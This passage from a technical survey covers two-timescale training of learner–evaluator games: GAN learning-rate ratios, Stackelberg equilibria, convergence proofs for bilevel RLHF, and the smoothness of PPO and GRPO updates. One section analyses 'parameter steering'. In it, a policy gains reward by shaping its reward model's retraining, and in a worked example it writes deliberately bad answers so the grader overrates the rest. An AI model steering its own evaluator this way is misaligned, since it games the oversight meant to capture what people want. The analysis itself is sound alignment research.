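All these thresholds apply near an equilibrium. A guarantee from any starting point needs more structure in the game and a higher ratio. *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games* (Ha, 2026) studies games in which the evaluator's problem satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition for every θ, so the evaluator cannot get stuck at a poor response. The learner's loss can have any smooth shape. Earlier proofs for this class used a ratio of order κ². Ha proves that for ratios of lower order, some games in the class keep training away from any critical point of Φ, even with exact gradients. If κ is 100, a ratio just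 above 100 is enough near an equilibrium, but the global guarantee needs one on the order of 10,000.

Larger ratios than that do not help either. If they come from smaller learner steps, the learner makes slower progress, and if they come from larger evaluator steps, the evaluator's noise accumulates in the learner's parameters. With the best fixed ratio and the best non-increasing steps, the number of updates needed to bring the typical gradient of Φ down to ε is, up to constants,

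κ²/ε² + κ⁴σ²/ε⁴

where σ² is the variance of the gradient noise. Doubling κ therefore multiplies the noise term by 16. A modified method called Smoothed-AGDA, which also pulls the learner towards a running average of its past parameters, replaces κ² and κ⁴ with κ and κ², up to logarithmic factors. So when the evaluator is badly conditioned, changing the algorithm can achieve something that tuning the two learning rates cannot. And a small gradient of Φ is still a weaker outcome than an equilibrium, since Φ may also be flat at a saddle or a maximum.

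The easiest games are those in which f curves upwards in θ and downwards in w everywhere, by at least a fixed amount. Such a game has a single critical point, a strict Nash equilibrium, and the exact training flow reaches it from every starting point at every positive ratio. *O(1/k) Finite-Time Bound for Non-Linear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2025) proves that noisy two-timescale training converges to it at rate 1/k after k updates. *Convergence of two-timescale gradient descent ascent dynamics* (2025) studies finite ratios in a mean-field setting, where each side adjusts a probability distribution instead of one set of parameters.

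For a neural network, τ* cannot be computed before training because it depends on second derivatives at the equilibrium, whose location is not yet known. It is hard to compute even after training, because the final step of Fiez and Ratliff's construction finds the eigenvalues of a matrix whose row count is the number of learner parameters times the number of evaluator parameters. With 1,000 parameters on each side, the matrix has a million rows. The bound in terms of κ is simpler, but it requires the evaluator's smallest curvature and grows without limit as that curvature approaches zero. In practice, developers try several ratios.

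### Experiments on image GANs

Fiez and Ratliff did this with GANs on two sets of small images, CIFAR-10 and CelebA. They used residual networks, the non-saturating loss and Mescheder and colleagues' gradient penalty on real data. The generator's learning rate started at 0.0001 and the discriminator's at 1, 2, 4 or 8 times that. Both rates decayed together, so their nominal ratio stayed fixed. They repeated each setting three times and measured the FID, for which lower is better. The scores below are for a generator whose parameters are a long running average over training, which gave the best results on CIFAR-10.

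| Data, penalty weight, updates | τ = 1 | τ = 2 | τ = 4 | τ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10, 150,000 | 26.29 | 22.36 | 21.62 | 22.52 |
| CIFAR-10, 1, 150,000 | 24.60 | 21.05 | 19.49 | 20.27 |
| CIFAR-10, 1, 300,000 | 22.40 | 18.50 | 17.72 | 18.45 |
| CelebA, 10, 150,000 | 7.07 | 6.05 | 5.93 | 6.43 |
| CelebA, 1, 150,000 | 7.01 | 5.86 | 5.59 | 5.70 |
| CelebA, 1, 300,000 | 5.72 | 5.00 | 4.95 | 5.21 |

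In every row, τ = 4 gave the best score and τ = 1 the worst, with most of the gain coming from raising τ from 1 to 2. The differences between τ = 1 and the other ratios are large compared with the standard errors, which are at most 0.4 on CIFAR-10 and 0.22 on CelebA. The difference between τ = 2 and τ = 4 on CelebA is sometimes too small to be meaningful. Averaging the parameters over a longer stretch of training helped most at τ = 1 on CIFAR-10. Averaging cancels rotation as well as noise, so this result is consistent with a faster discriminator reducing cycling but does not prove it.

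The effect of raising τ also depended on the penalty weight. On CelebA at 150,000 updates, going from τ = 4 to τ = 8 lost 44% of the improvement over τ = 1 when the weight was 10, but 8% when it was 1. Fiez and Ratliff explain this with the Dirac-GAN, where the Schur complement is inversely proportional to the penalty weight and the discriminator's damping is proportional to the weight times τ. A strong penalty already damps the discriminator and leaves the generator with little curvature, so a faster discriminator helps less and eventually slows convergence. The evidence for the same effect in large networks is modest. On CIFAR-10 the losses were 19% at weight 10 and 15% at weight 1. The Dirac-GAN formula from the previous section also implies that the best ratio should fall by a factor of 100 when the weight rises from 1 to 10, but in these experiments it was 4 at both weights.

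These experiments do not test which equilibrium is reached. For GANs with this penalty, Fiez and Ratliff prove that the equilibrium is stable at every positive ratio if the generator can match the data exactly, so crossing a stability threshold does not explain why τ = 4 gave better results than τ = 1. Raising the ratio also raised the discriminator's learning rate, and the gains may come partly from that. RMSprop, the optimiser they used, rescales each gradient much as Adam does, so the effective ratios are unknown.

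Li and colleagues trained WGAN-GP on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 with the same learning rate, 0.001, for both networks. They obtained reasonable images, which they present as evidence that a large ratio may be unnecessary. This is compatible with the theory, because κ is the threshold for the worst game with that condition number, and many games have a τ* below 1. However, the networks may never have converged and may only have stayed in a region where the images look good.

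### What happens far from an equilibrium

A stable equilibrium attracts only runs that come close enough to it, and Fiez and Ratliff acknowledge that this region may be arbitrarily small. The ratio of learning rates also changes the region's shape. In one of their two-parameter games, which has one strict Nash equilibrium and two other strict Stackelberg equilibria, training from (−10, −2) went to the distant Nash equilibrium at equal rates but to a much closer Stackelberg equilibrium at higher ratios. From some other starting points, training had not reached any equilibrium after 75,000 updates.

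Some games have no equilibrium to reach. Hsieh and colleagues study

f = θw + ε(½w² − ¼w⁴), with ε small and positive

The only critical point is the origin, where f_ww = ε is positive, so the evaluator is at a local minimum of its score. They prove that at equal learning rates there is an attracting cycle near the circle of radius 1.15. The cycle contains no critical point, and it traps both plain gradient training and several methods designed to stop cycling. Adam also failed on this game in their simulations.

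A faster evaluator does not break the cycle. The training equations are dθ/dt = −w and dw/dt = τ[θ + ε(w − w³)]. Differentiating the evaluator's equation and substituting the learner's gives

d²w/dt² − τε(1 − 3w²) · dw/dt + τw = 0

This is the van der Pol equation, a classic model of self-sustaining oscillation. For every positive τ and ε, every starting point except the origin leads to a single cycle. With ε = 1, the evaluator is the cubic one from the discussion of assumption A4. If the evaluator is very fast, w keeps jumping between its upper and lower responses as θ falls and rises, so the pair never settles even though the learner always faces a well-trained evaluator.

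A cycle can also keep runs from reaching a stable point. In another of Hsieh and colleagues' games, a stable critical point near (0.08, 0.41) lies inside a repelling cycle, which lies inside an attracting one. Runs that start outside the repelling cycle are pushed outwards, so they are very unlikely to reach the point. The second derivatives there are about 0.46 for the learner and 0.37 for the evaluator, so the evaluator is at a local minimum, as in the valley game. The point is therefore not the desirable solution that Hsieh and colleagues call it, and it stops attracting runs once τ exceeds about 1.24. The example still shows that local stability is a poor guide to where a typical run will end.

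*On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization* (Letcher, 2020) proves that no reasonable algorithm can avoid such failures in every game. An algorithm is reasonable if it stops only at critical points and avoids strict maxima, where either player could lower its loss by moving in any direction. Letcher constructs a two-player game in which both losses grow without limit far from the origin and the only critical point is a strict maximum. In this game, every reasonable algorithm must either diverge to infinite loss or keep moving forever. Each player's loss differs from its counterpart in a zero-sum game only by terms that depend on the other player's parameters alone. These terms don't affect a player's gradient with respect to its own parameters, so ordinary gradient training behaves exactly as it would in the zero-sum game.

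Adding an equilibrium to the game is not enough to restore the guarantee. Letcher changes the game only in a tiny region around the origin, making the critical point a strict minimum and also a strict Nash equilibrium. Shrinking the region brings the probability that a randomly started run fails to converge arbitrarily close to 1. A theorem guaranteeing local convergence at every ratio would apply to this equilibrium but would be almost useless for a randomly started run.

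Both papers use games with two parameters and leave open whether such cycles occur in large networks. High dimensions could make the problem worse, since they allow more complicated motion than a cycle, but real training losses may have structure that excludes such games.

Computational complexity sets a further limit. Li and colleagues summarise results by Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis for zero-sum games with constraints on the parameters. In these games, deciding whether a local Nash equilibrium exists is NP-hard, and finding an approximate one is PPAD-complete. PPAD-complete means as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general two-player matrix game, for which nobody knows an efficient method. Ha cites a 2026 result by Bernasconi and co-authors that even approximate critical points can be hard to find. These worst-case results apply to every algorithm, so no choice of τ can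 avoid them. Ha's global guarantee avoids them only by assuming that the evaluator's problem is easy to solve for every θ.

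## When the evaluator has a loss of its own

Developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and giving the policy low scores does not in itself improve those predictions. If every score rises by 10, the policy's average score rises by 10, but the Bradley–Terry loss stays the same because it depends only on differences between scores. The game between a policy and its reward model is therefore usually general-sum. Two-timescale training can still converge in such a game, but it may converge to a point that is not a Stackelberg equilibrium, however fast the evaluator learns.

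### The missing term

Let F(θ, w) be the learner's loss and G(θ, w) the evaluator's. As before, Φ(θ) = F(θ, λ(θ)) is the learner's loss after the evaluator has replied. By the chain rule,

dΦ/dθ = ∂F/∂θ + ∂F/∂w · dλ/dθ

Ordinary training follows only the ∂F/∂θ term of the learner's total gradient. The other term is the effect of θ on the evaluator's best response, multiplied by the effect of that response on the learner's loss. This term vanishes if the game is zero-sum or if the two sides share a single loss. In most other games, ∂F/∂w is nonzero at the best response, even though ∂G/∂w is zero there. Weight decay is enough to cause this. If a GAN is zero-sum apart from a penalty (μ/2)‖w‖² on the discriminator, ∂F/∂w at the best response is μw.

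Under Borkar's assumptions, a learner that uses its ordinary gradient stops where ∂F/∂θ is zero at w = λ(θ). Take these two losses:

F = ½(θ − 1)² + θw

G = ½(w − θ)²

The evaluator's loss is lowest when w = θ, so λ(θ) = θ. The learner's partial gradient is θ − 1 + w, which becomes 2θ − 1 once w has reached θ. Training therefore stops at θ = 1/2, where the learner's loss is 0.375. But if we put w = θ into F before minimising, we get Φ = ½(θ − 1)² + θ², which is lowest at θ = 1/3, with a loss of 0.333. At θ = 1/2, reducing θ slightly would still lower the learner's loss, because the evaluator would then reduce w. The partial gradient omits this effect because it treats w as fixed.

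A faster evaluator does not help, because the ratio τ only multiplies a gradient that is already zero at a resting point. Changing τ can affect whether the point is stable, but not where it is. In this example, the pair converges to (1/2, 1/2) at every positive τ.

The point (1/2, 1/2) is a Nash equilibrium, and the learner's loss is higher there than at the Stackelberg equilibrium. This is an instance of a known result that Fiez and colleagues restate. If the follower always has exactly one best response, the leader's loss at a Stackelberg equilibrium is never higher than at any Nash equilibrium. The follower may do better or worse at the Stackelberg equilibrium than at a Nash equilibrium. Here the evaluator's loss is zero at both points because it matches the learner perfectly.

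### Putting the term back

To include the missing term, the learner needs dλ/dθ. Differentiating the condition ∂G/∂w = 0 gives dλ/dθ = −G_ww⁻¹ · G_wθ, where the subscripts denote second derivatives. Fiez and colleagues therefore have the leader follow the total derivative

∂F/∂θ − ∂F/∂w · G_ww⁻¹ · G_wθ

while the follower keeps taking ordinary gradient steps at a faster rate. In the example this expression is θ − 1 + w + θ, which is zero at θ = 1/3 when w = θ. Their convergence proof needs much the same assumptions as Borkar's, though a local version applies to runs that start close enough to an equilibrium.

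The total derivative also changes zero-sum training, because the extra term vanishes only once the evaluator has reached its best response to the learner. In the ridge game the learner's equation becomes dθ/dt = −2θ for any w, so the pair converges at every ratio, whereas with ordinary gradients it converges only when τ is above 2. Fiez and colleagues warn that in general-sum games even this update can cycle or settle at a point that is not a Stackelberg equilibrium. That risk is greatest when the two speeds are close. With a fast enough evaluator, the learner effectively does gradient descent on Φ.

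The inverse of G_ww is the hardest part to compute, because the matrix has one row and one column for every evaluator parameter. For a reward model with a billion parameters, that is 10¹⁸ entries. Some methods instead differentiate through a few of the evaluator's future gradient steps. LOLA, a method for multi-agent learning, uses one step, while "unrolled" GANs use several. In the example, with an evaluator step size of 0.1, using one step moves the learner's stopping point from 0.5 to 0.476, ten steps move it to 0.377, and fifty to 0.334. Using only a few steps therefore recovers only part of the missing term, and using many takes more memory and computation.

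Hong, Wai and colleagues (2022), in *A Two-Timescale Stochastic Algorithm Framework for Bilevel Optimization*, show how to do this with noisy data and a single loop. In a bilevel problem, the outer loss depends on the solution of an inner problem, as Φ does. Their algorithm, TTSA, takes larger steps on the inner problem and smaller ones on the outer problem, and its outer step includes the missing term. It estimates the inverse matrix without forming it, using the matrix version of the series 1/(1 − q) = 1 + q + q² + …. To estimate the sum, it multiplies a random number of factors, each computed from fresh data. The number of factors needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of updates, but a flatter inner loss requires more factors.

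The central assumption is that the inner loss is strongly convex in w for every θ, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction. This guarantees a single best response and an invertible G_ww. The rate then depends on the outer loss Φ:

- If Φ is strongly convex too, the expected squared distance from the best θ falls as K^(−2/3) after K updates.
- If Φ is not convex and θ is unconstrained, the expected squared gradient of Φ falls as K^(−2/5). This bound applies to an update picked at random from the run, not to the last one.

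Zeng and colleagues obtained the same exponents. In the non-convex case, reducing the squared gradient to 0.01 takes on the order of 100,000 noisy derivative estimates for each of the outer and inner problems, ignoring constants and logarithms. An earlier nested-loop method needed on the order of 10,000 for the outer problem but a million for the inner one. Hong and colleagues know of no general way to check whether Φ is convex, so someone has to work it out for each application. Their reinforcement-learning application is an actor-critic method whose critic is linear in fixed features.

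Penalty methods avoid second derivatives. In the example, one would minimise F + c·G over θ and w together, with a large constant c to keep w close to its best response. The solution is θ = 1/(3 − 1/c), which is 0.345 for c = 10 and 0.334 for c = 100. However, w ends up slightly below θ, because the joint minimisation also moves the evaluator in whatever direction lowers the learner's loss. If the learner were a policy, developers would be training the reward model partly to lower the policy's loss.

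Other methods are still described as Stackelberg games but leave out the indirect term. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (Martinez, Lu and colleagues, 2025) splits a game-playing agent into a slow network that predicts future reward and a fast one that processes what the agent sees. Martinez and colleagues write out the full gradient for the slow network, but drop the indirect term because it takes too much computation and rely on two learning rates instead. The slow network minimises the mean squared prediction error, and the fast one minimises the variance of that error. These losses differ by the square of the average error, so the dropped term is generally nonzero unless the average error is zero. They report convergence to a first-order stationary point of the game, but (1/2, 1/2) in the example is also such a point, in the sense that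 both individual gradients are zero there. They cite the theory of Hong and colleagues for their learning rates, but the outer update in that theory keeps the indirect term.

### Proofs for alignment mostly put the reward model first

The modeller chooses which side leads. *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) derives one algorithm in which the policy leads and another in which a learned model of its environment leads. For language models, Gauthier and colleagues make the policy the leader, as does STA-RLHF, which *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes as a nested search for a Stackelberg equilibrium. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), both players write answers, and a single language model plays both roles.

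Most convergence proofs for online RLHF use the opposite order. The reward model leads, and the policy follows by training to its optimum against whatever reward it gets. The reward model is trained to predict people's preferences between answers that this optimal policy would write. This is the approach in *PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023), *SAIL* (Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024), *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (Shen, Yang and Chen, 2024) and *On the Global Convergence of Online RLHF with Neural Parametrization* (Gaur, Bedi and colleagues, 2024). The most recent analysis, *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), builds on SAIL.

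With this order of play, the policy must be the fast side, so the idealised limit is τ → 0 instead of τ → ∞. These proofs therefore do not cover a run with a slow policy and a fast reward model, the case Borkar's theorem addresses when the policy is the learner.

| Work | Main assumptions | What it proves | Language models trained? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues | One best policy for each reward, Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition on the policy's problem, exact derivatives | Average squared gradient of the reward model's objective falls as 1/T after T updates | No, simulated robots |
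| Shen and colleagues | Finite sets of states and actions, a solver for the policy's problem | A first-order penalty method converges to accuracy ε in about c/ε steps, up to logarithms | No, simulations |
| Gaur and colleagues | Neural networks, with a "weak gradient domination" condition on the reward loss | Global error ε from about ε^(−7/2) samples | No, theory only |
| Ding and colleagues | The policy can represent the exact solution of the KL-penalised problem | Two levels reduce to one loss | Yes, but the assumption is an idealisation |
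| Wu and colleagues | Log-linear policy in a bounded region, every parameter direction affects the policy | Error ε from about (1/ε)·log(1/ε) samples, for SAIL with an added penalty | Yes, and some runs come close to the assumptions |

PARL argues that ordinary online RLHF treats the comparisons as given when it fits the reward model, although the reward also affects which answers people will compare. Chakraborty and colleagues add the missing derivative using the same implicit formula as above. This requires a unique best policy, which they say restricts the proof to tabular policies (with a separate parameter for each action in each situation) or softmax ones. They also assume access to exact gradients and second derivatives. On simulated robot tasks with a simulated teacher in place of people, their algorithm needed up to 63% fewer samples than earlier methods.

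Shen and colleagues object that the expected reward is not convex in the policy's parameters, so the derivative of the best policy may not exist. They penalize the gap between the current policy's value and the best attainable value, with weight c. Keeping this gap below 0.01 requires c to be on the order of 100, and the number of iterations grows in proportion to c.

Gaur and colleagues come closest to handling real networks. They train two policies, one on the reward alone and the other on the reward plus a small multiple of the reward model's own objective. They then approximate the missing derivative by dividing the difference between the resulting gradients by that multiple. Their gradient-domination condition limits how far the reward loss can be above its minimum where its gradient is small. This replaces convexity with another assumption about the shape of the loss that has no simple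 test in a large network. Reaching an error of 0.01 also takes a discouraging number of samples, on the order of ten million before constants.

### What SAIL converges to

Ding and colleagues consider second-order methods infeasible for models with billions of parameters, and avoid them by solving the policy's problem exactly. The optimal policy π for a reward r under a KL penalty of weight β satisfies

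r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt x

Here π_ref is the reference policy. Substituting this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss cancels the prompt term and leaves a single loss for the policy, with no separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way of training a policy on a fixed set of comparisons, uses the same substitution. In SAIL the current policy writes both answers, so the gradient has an extra part that changes which answers the policy writes. The substitution is exact only if the policy can represent any distribution over answers. Gaur and colleagues criticise this assumption because it treats a language model as a table.

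The extra part of the gradient can also move the optimum. Suppose that a prompt has two possible answers, that people prefer the better one 80% of the time, that the reference policy writes each half the time, and that β = 1. For the reward that explains these preferences, the optimal KL-penalised policy writes the better answer 80% of the time, but SAIL's objective is highest when the policy writes it about 72% of the time. The objective measures how predictable people's choices are on the policy's own answers, so training can raise it by changing the answers. When the policy writes the same answer twice, people's choice between the copies can be predicted no better than chance, and a more varied policy produces fewer such pairs.

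Wu and colleagues point out that SAIL lacked a formal convergence analysis, and they show why one is difficult. Their policies are log-linear: the logarithm of each answer's probability is a weighted sum of fixed features, up to a normalising constant. They can prove that SAIL's objective is strongly concave only when βB is below about 0.174, where B is the largest distance the parameters may move from their starting point. Because they scale the features to length at most 1, the implied rewards of any two answers then differ by less than 0.35, so the proof covers only policies whose implied reward model never gives one answer more than a 59% chance of beating another.

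To extend the result, they penalise the KL divergence from the reference policy to the current one, the reverse of the usual direction in RLHF. The penalty's curvature is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to each direction of parameter change. If every direction affects the probabilities, a heavy enough penalty makes the objective strongly concave throughout the bounded region. Training then converges to the best point for the penalised objective. On the original objective, this point falls short of the best one by an amount at most proportional to the square of the penalty's weight, as long as the curvature stays bounded away from zero.

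In the convergence bound as printed, the factor that multiplies the error at each step is below 1 only if the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature is under about 1.62. Standard results for strongly concave functions cover any ratio, so a different proof could probably reach the same conclusion without this restriction. Wu and colleagues also assume a small bound on the largest curvature, because the bound they can derive is too large to give a meaningful rate.

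They trained language models with the new penalty. GPT-4 judged how often each model's answers beat the preferred answers in UltraFeedback, a dataset of comparisons. In the LoRA runs, they trained small matrices added throughout the network, and in the last-layer runs, they trained only the final linear layer.

| Model | Training | DPO | SAIL | SAIL with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters | LoRA | 0% | 1% | 3% |
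| Phi-3, 3.8 billion | LoRA | 11% | 15% | 30% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | LoRA | 22% | 23% | 34% |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | Last layer | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Phi-3, 3.8 billion | Last layer | 13% | 16% | 23% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | Last layer | 0% | 5% | 13% |

The last-layer scores for the penalised version are the best of three penalty weights. The penalty raised the win rate in every row. In the LoRA run with Phi-3, however, losses also rose from 25% to 30% as ties became less common, and the average GPT-4 score was slightly lower than for plain SAIL. Wu and colleagues say that the LoRA runs fall outside their assumptions and that the last-layer runs match them most closely.

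Even the last-layer runs do not match the theory exactly. Adding the same vector to the output weights of every token shifts all the token scores equally and leaves the policy unchanged, so the Fisher matrix is zero in those directions. Ignoring those directions would fix this. A harder problem is that the theory treats a whole answer as one choice, while a language model chooses token by token and normalises its probabilities each time. The normalising constants do not cancel between two answers, so the log-linear formula fails for whole answers.

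### Should the policy take the reward model's reply into account?

When the policy leads, the missing term is its influence on how the reward model will score it after retraining. A policy that follows the total derivative earns more by steering its own grader. Gauthier and colleagues nevertheless argue that this makes the policy better aligned. They call the missing term "parameter steering" and show that including it amounts to training on an adjusted reward:

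adjusted reward = r(x, y) + ḡ · I(x, y)

I(x, y) is the influence of an answer, meaning how the reward model's fitted parameters would change if that answer had slightly more weight in the training data. The vector ḡ is the direction in parameter space that most raises the policy's average score. An answer therefore gets a bonus if training the reward model on it raises that average score.

A small case shows why they expect the steering term to help. Suppose the reward model has a single parameter w and scores an answer as w times its length. A concise answer has length 1 and a true value of 1, and a padded one has length 2 and a true value of 0. People report the true values, and developers fit w to them by least squares on the policy's current answers. While w is positive, the padded answer scores twice as high as the concise one, so ordinary training makes the policy pad more. Refitting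 lowers w so that it is always the best fit to the current answers, but padding still increases until every answer is padded and w is zero. Gauthier and colleagues call this kind of failure "alignment collapse". With the steering term, the policy stays concise, because each padded answer would lower the score of every other answer after the reward model is retrained.

But the same term can do harm. Suppose the reward model scores an answer as w times its politeness, where a polite answer has politeness 1 and a true value of 1, and a rude one has politeness −1 and a true value of −5. Ordinary training produces only polite answers. If a fraction p of the answers is rude, people's harsh ratings of them raise w to 1 + 4p, and the average score becomes (1 + 4p)(1 − 2p). This score peaks when one answer in eight is rude, at 1.125 instead of 1, while the average true value falls from 1 to 0.25.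 Including the steering term therefore rewards the policy for writing some terrible answers, because they make the reward model overrate the rest.

In both cases the evaluator is always at its best response, people's labels are honest and the evaluator's loss is strongly convex, but the reward model is too simple to represent the true values. If it could represent them exactly, and the policy's answers were varied enough to identify them, the evaluator's best response would be the same for every policy. Then dλ/dθ would be zero and the steering term would disappear, apart from any effect of regularisation on the fit. So the term matters most when the reward model poorly represents what people want.

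Gauthier and colleagues built a practical version called foresighted policy optimisation, which replaces the inverse matrix with a first-order estimate of influence that takes less computation. In a test with Llama-3.2-1B, it produced better-aligned answers than standard iterative RLHF. That is evidence that steering helped in that setting, but restoring the full term would also restore the incentive to write rude answers in the example above. The theorem that leading never hurts the leader doesn't rule this out, because it measures the policy's success by the reward model's score.

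## Checking smoothness and bounded parameters in language-model training

The Lipschitz assumption (A1) limits how fast the updates change with the parameters θ and w, and places no condition on how the reward changes from one text to another. Discrete text and pass-or-fail rewards therefore do not by themselves violate A1, even though changing one token can move an answer's reward from 0 to 1.

### Smooth in the parameters

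For a prompt x, the policy's expected reward is a sum over possible answers y:

J(θ) = Σ π_θ(y|x) · r(x, y)

Only the probabilities depend on θ. They come from a softmax, which turns the network's output scores into probabilities smoothly. The gradient is therefore

∇J(θ) = Σ r(x, y) · ∇π_θ(y|x)

and nothing in it requires differentiating the reward. Suppose there are two possible answers, only one of which passes the check, and the policy gives that one with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Then J(θ) = p, and its slope p(1 − p) changes smoothly and is never above 1/4.

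*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for log-linear policies with one correct answer per prompt. The gradient of J is at most 2VX and the curvature of J is at most 4VX², where V = p(1 − p) is the variance of the reward and X measures the size of the features. *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR* (Suk and Duan, 2026) notes that similar bounds hold for transformers on any bounded set of parameters. The constants grow with the length of the answer, because its log-probability is a sum over tokens.

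A1 also requires the policy's update to change smoothly with w. If a reward model supplies the scores, r(x, y) in the gradient becomes r_w(x, y), so this requirement holds if each answer's score is a smooth function of w.

### Kinks, thresholds and clipping

Smoothness can fail inside the network. The GAN proof excluded ReLU because its slope jumps at zero, but most recent language models use smooth activations such as SiLU. The problem is more serious in mixture-of-experts models, where a router sends each token to the few sub-networks with the highest routing scores. A tiny parameter change can swap one sub-network for another and make the output probabilities jump.

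A threshold on a learned score also violates A1. If the reward is 1 whenever r_w(x, y) exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise, an update that moves an answer's score from 0.499 to 0.501 changes its reward from 0 to 1. The policy's average update barely changes if that answer is rare, but it can change a lot if many answers cross the threshold together. Replacing the threshold with a steep sigmoid restores A1, but the Lipschitz constant is large.

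Clipping creates another kink. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm for RLHF, takes several gradient steps on each batch of answers. Let ρ be a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the batch. Let A be the advantage, an estimate of how much better the answer is than expected. PPO maximises the average of

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − δ, 1 + δ) · A)

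where clip moves any value outside the range to its nearest end, and δ is often 0.2. If A is positive, the token's gradient vanishes once ρ exceeds 1 + δ. If A is negative, it vanishes once ρ falls below 1 − δ. *KLip-PPO* (2026) describes this as a one-sided trust region, because the gradient stays on when the policy has moved in the wrong direction. The objective is continuous, but the update is its gradient, which drops abruptly to zero at the boundary.

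The jump usually affects few tokens. On the first step after sampling, ρ is 1 and nothing is clipped. In *Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization*, Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2025) measured ρ on more than a billion tokens from later steps and found it sharply concentrated around 1, though more widely spread in a mixture-of-experts model. They replace the clip with a smooth gate that multiplies each token's gradient by 4s(1 − s), where s = σ(k(ρ − 1)) and k sets how sharply the gate closes. With k = 1, this factor is 0.99 at ρ = 1.2 and 0.42 at ρ = 3. In their experiments, the gated runs learned for longer and scored higher before diverging. They acknowledge that all the methods may eventually become unstable, so the kink was probably not the only cause of divergence.

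Removing the clip without replacing it is worse. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) removed both the clip and the correction by ρ, and training collapsed. Training stayed stable when tokens with extreme probabilities were dropped instead. *Smooth Gate Functions for Soft Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that most methods in this family still clip abruptly.

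A convergence proof can also allow for the kink that clipping creates. In *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, Su, Liu and colleagues (2026) rely on the smoothness of the expected reward and treat clipping as a bias. Their bound on this bias is proportional to κ(1 + 1/δ)², where κ limits the KL divergence between the policy that generated the batch and the current one. The factor (1 + 1/δ)² is 36 at δ = 0.2, but the bias disappears as κ goes to zero. With a two-timescale schedule, their bounds on the policy's squared gradient and the critic's squared lag both shrink as T^(−2/5) after T updates, the same exponent that Zeng and colleagues found for non-convex losses. However, the proof assumes that the critic can represent the true values exactly and that the reward never changes. The model trained at the faster speed is therefore the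 critic, and the result does not extend to a co-trained reward model. Su and colleagues also say that it does not cover unrestricted neural networks.

### Dividing by the group's spread

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) needs no critic. For each prompt, it samples a group of G answers and computes the advantage of answer i as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Suppose one answer in a group of eight scores ε and the rest score 0. The mean is ε/8, so that answer is 7ε/8 above it, and the standard deviation is √7·ε/8. Its advantage is therefore 7/√7 = √7, or about 2.65, for every ε > 0. (Code that computes the sample standard deviation gives 2.47.) At ε = 0 the formula is 0/0, and *Where Groups Split* (2026) states the usual convention of setting every advantage to zero. If ε is slightly negative, the same answer gets −2.65. An arbitrarily small change in the reward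 model therefore produces a full-size change in the policy update.

*ViRA* (2026) describes the opposite case. If all 12 answers in a group are correct and one receives a tiny extra penalty, that answer's advantage is −3.32, while a wrong answer in a group split evenly between right and wrong gets only −1.

Most code adds a small constant c to the denominator. In the example, the winner's advantage becomes

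(7ε/8) / (√7·ε/8 + c)

which is zero at ε = 0 and continuous. But with c = 10⁻⁴ its slope there is 8,750, and it has already reached 2.03 at ε = 0.001. A1 now holds for this step, but with a constant so large that it is of little practical use. Borkar's proof bounds the error in the policy's direction by the Lipschitz constant times the evaluator's lag, so a lag that shifts scores by a thousandth could still change the direction almost completely.

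Pass-or-fail rewards mostly avoid the problem. If k of the G answers are correct, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, which lies between 0.33 and 0.5 for a mixed group of eight. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that the update from such a group equals this standard deviation times a direction that contrasts correct answers with incorrect ones. A group whose answers are all correct or all incorrect contributes nothing. With a fixed check, the average update is also smooth in θ, because the sampled rewards are always 0 or 1 and θ changes only their probabilities.

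Fractional rewards can be more troublesome. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, trained models to recommend films and tried rewarding each film by the share of people who had suggested it. A film that one person in 40 had named could then receive the same advantage as one that all 40 had named. One run diverged, and its KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47. They call this amplification a worst case, because a run on another model with a control on answer length trained well.

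Co-training makes small spreads in scores more likely. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies a student model trained with GRPO against a critic that learns to tell the student's answers from a teacher's. For a given average student score, the critic's loss is lowest when all the student's answers score the same. In a 1,500-step run, about 8.5% of groups of answers had a spread below 15% of the overall spread, and this share hardly changed during training. Noise in the critic's scores has a larger effect on the advantages in these groups.

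The Dirac-GAN shows how this changes the dynamics. Suppose the generator's outputs are scattered around θ and each output y receives the reward −wy. Ordinary training updates θ in proportion to w, so the updates shrink as the discriminator flattens. Under GRPO, the size of w cancels, so w affects the update only through its sign. With a gradient penalty on the discriminator, the generator and discriminator still converge if both learning rates shrink suitably. At a fixed learning rate, however, the generator keeps stepping back and forth around the data, even without noise.

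### What the repairs change

Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026), in *MDP-GRPO*, call the problem "low-variance amplification" and bound the advantages with a tanh function. But a normalised advantage in a group of eight cannot exceed 2.65 even without tanh, and tanh does not remove the jump at zero. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, as *ViRA* does, stops a nearly unanimous group from outweighing the others, but it would not help the Dirac-GAN, where all the scores in the batch flatten at once.

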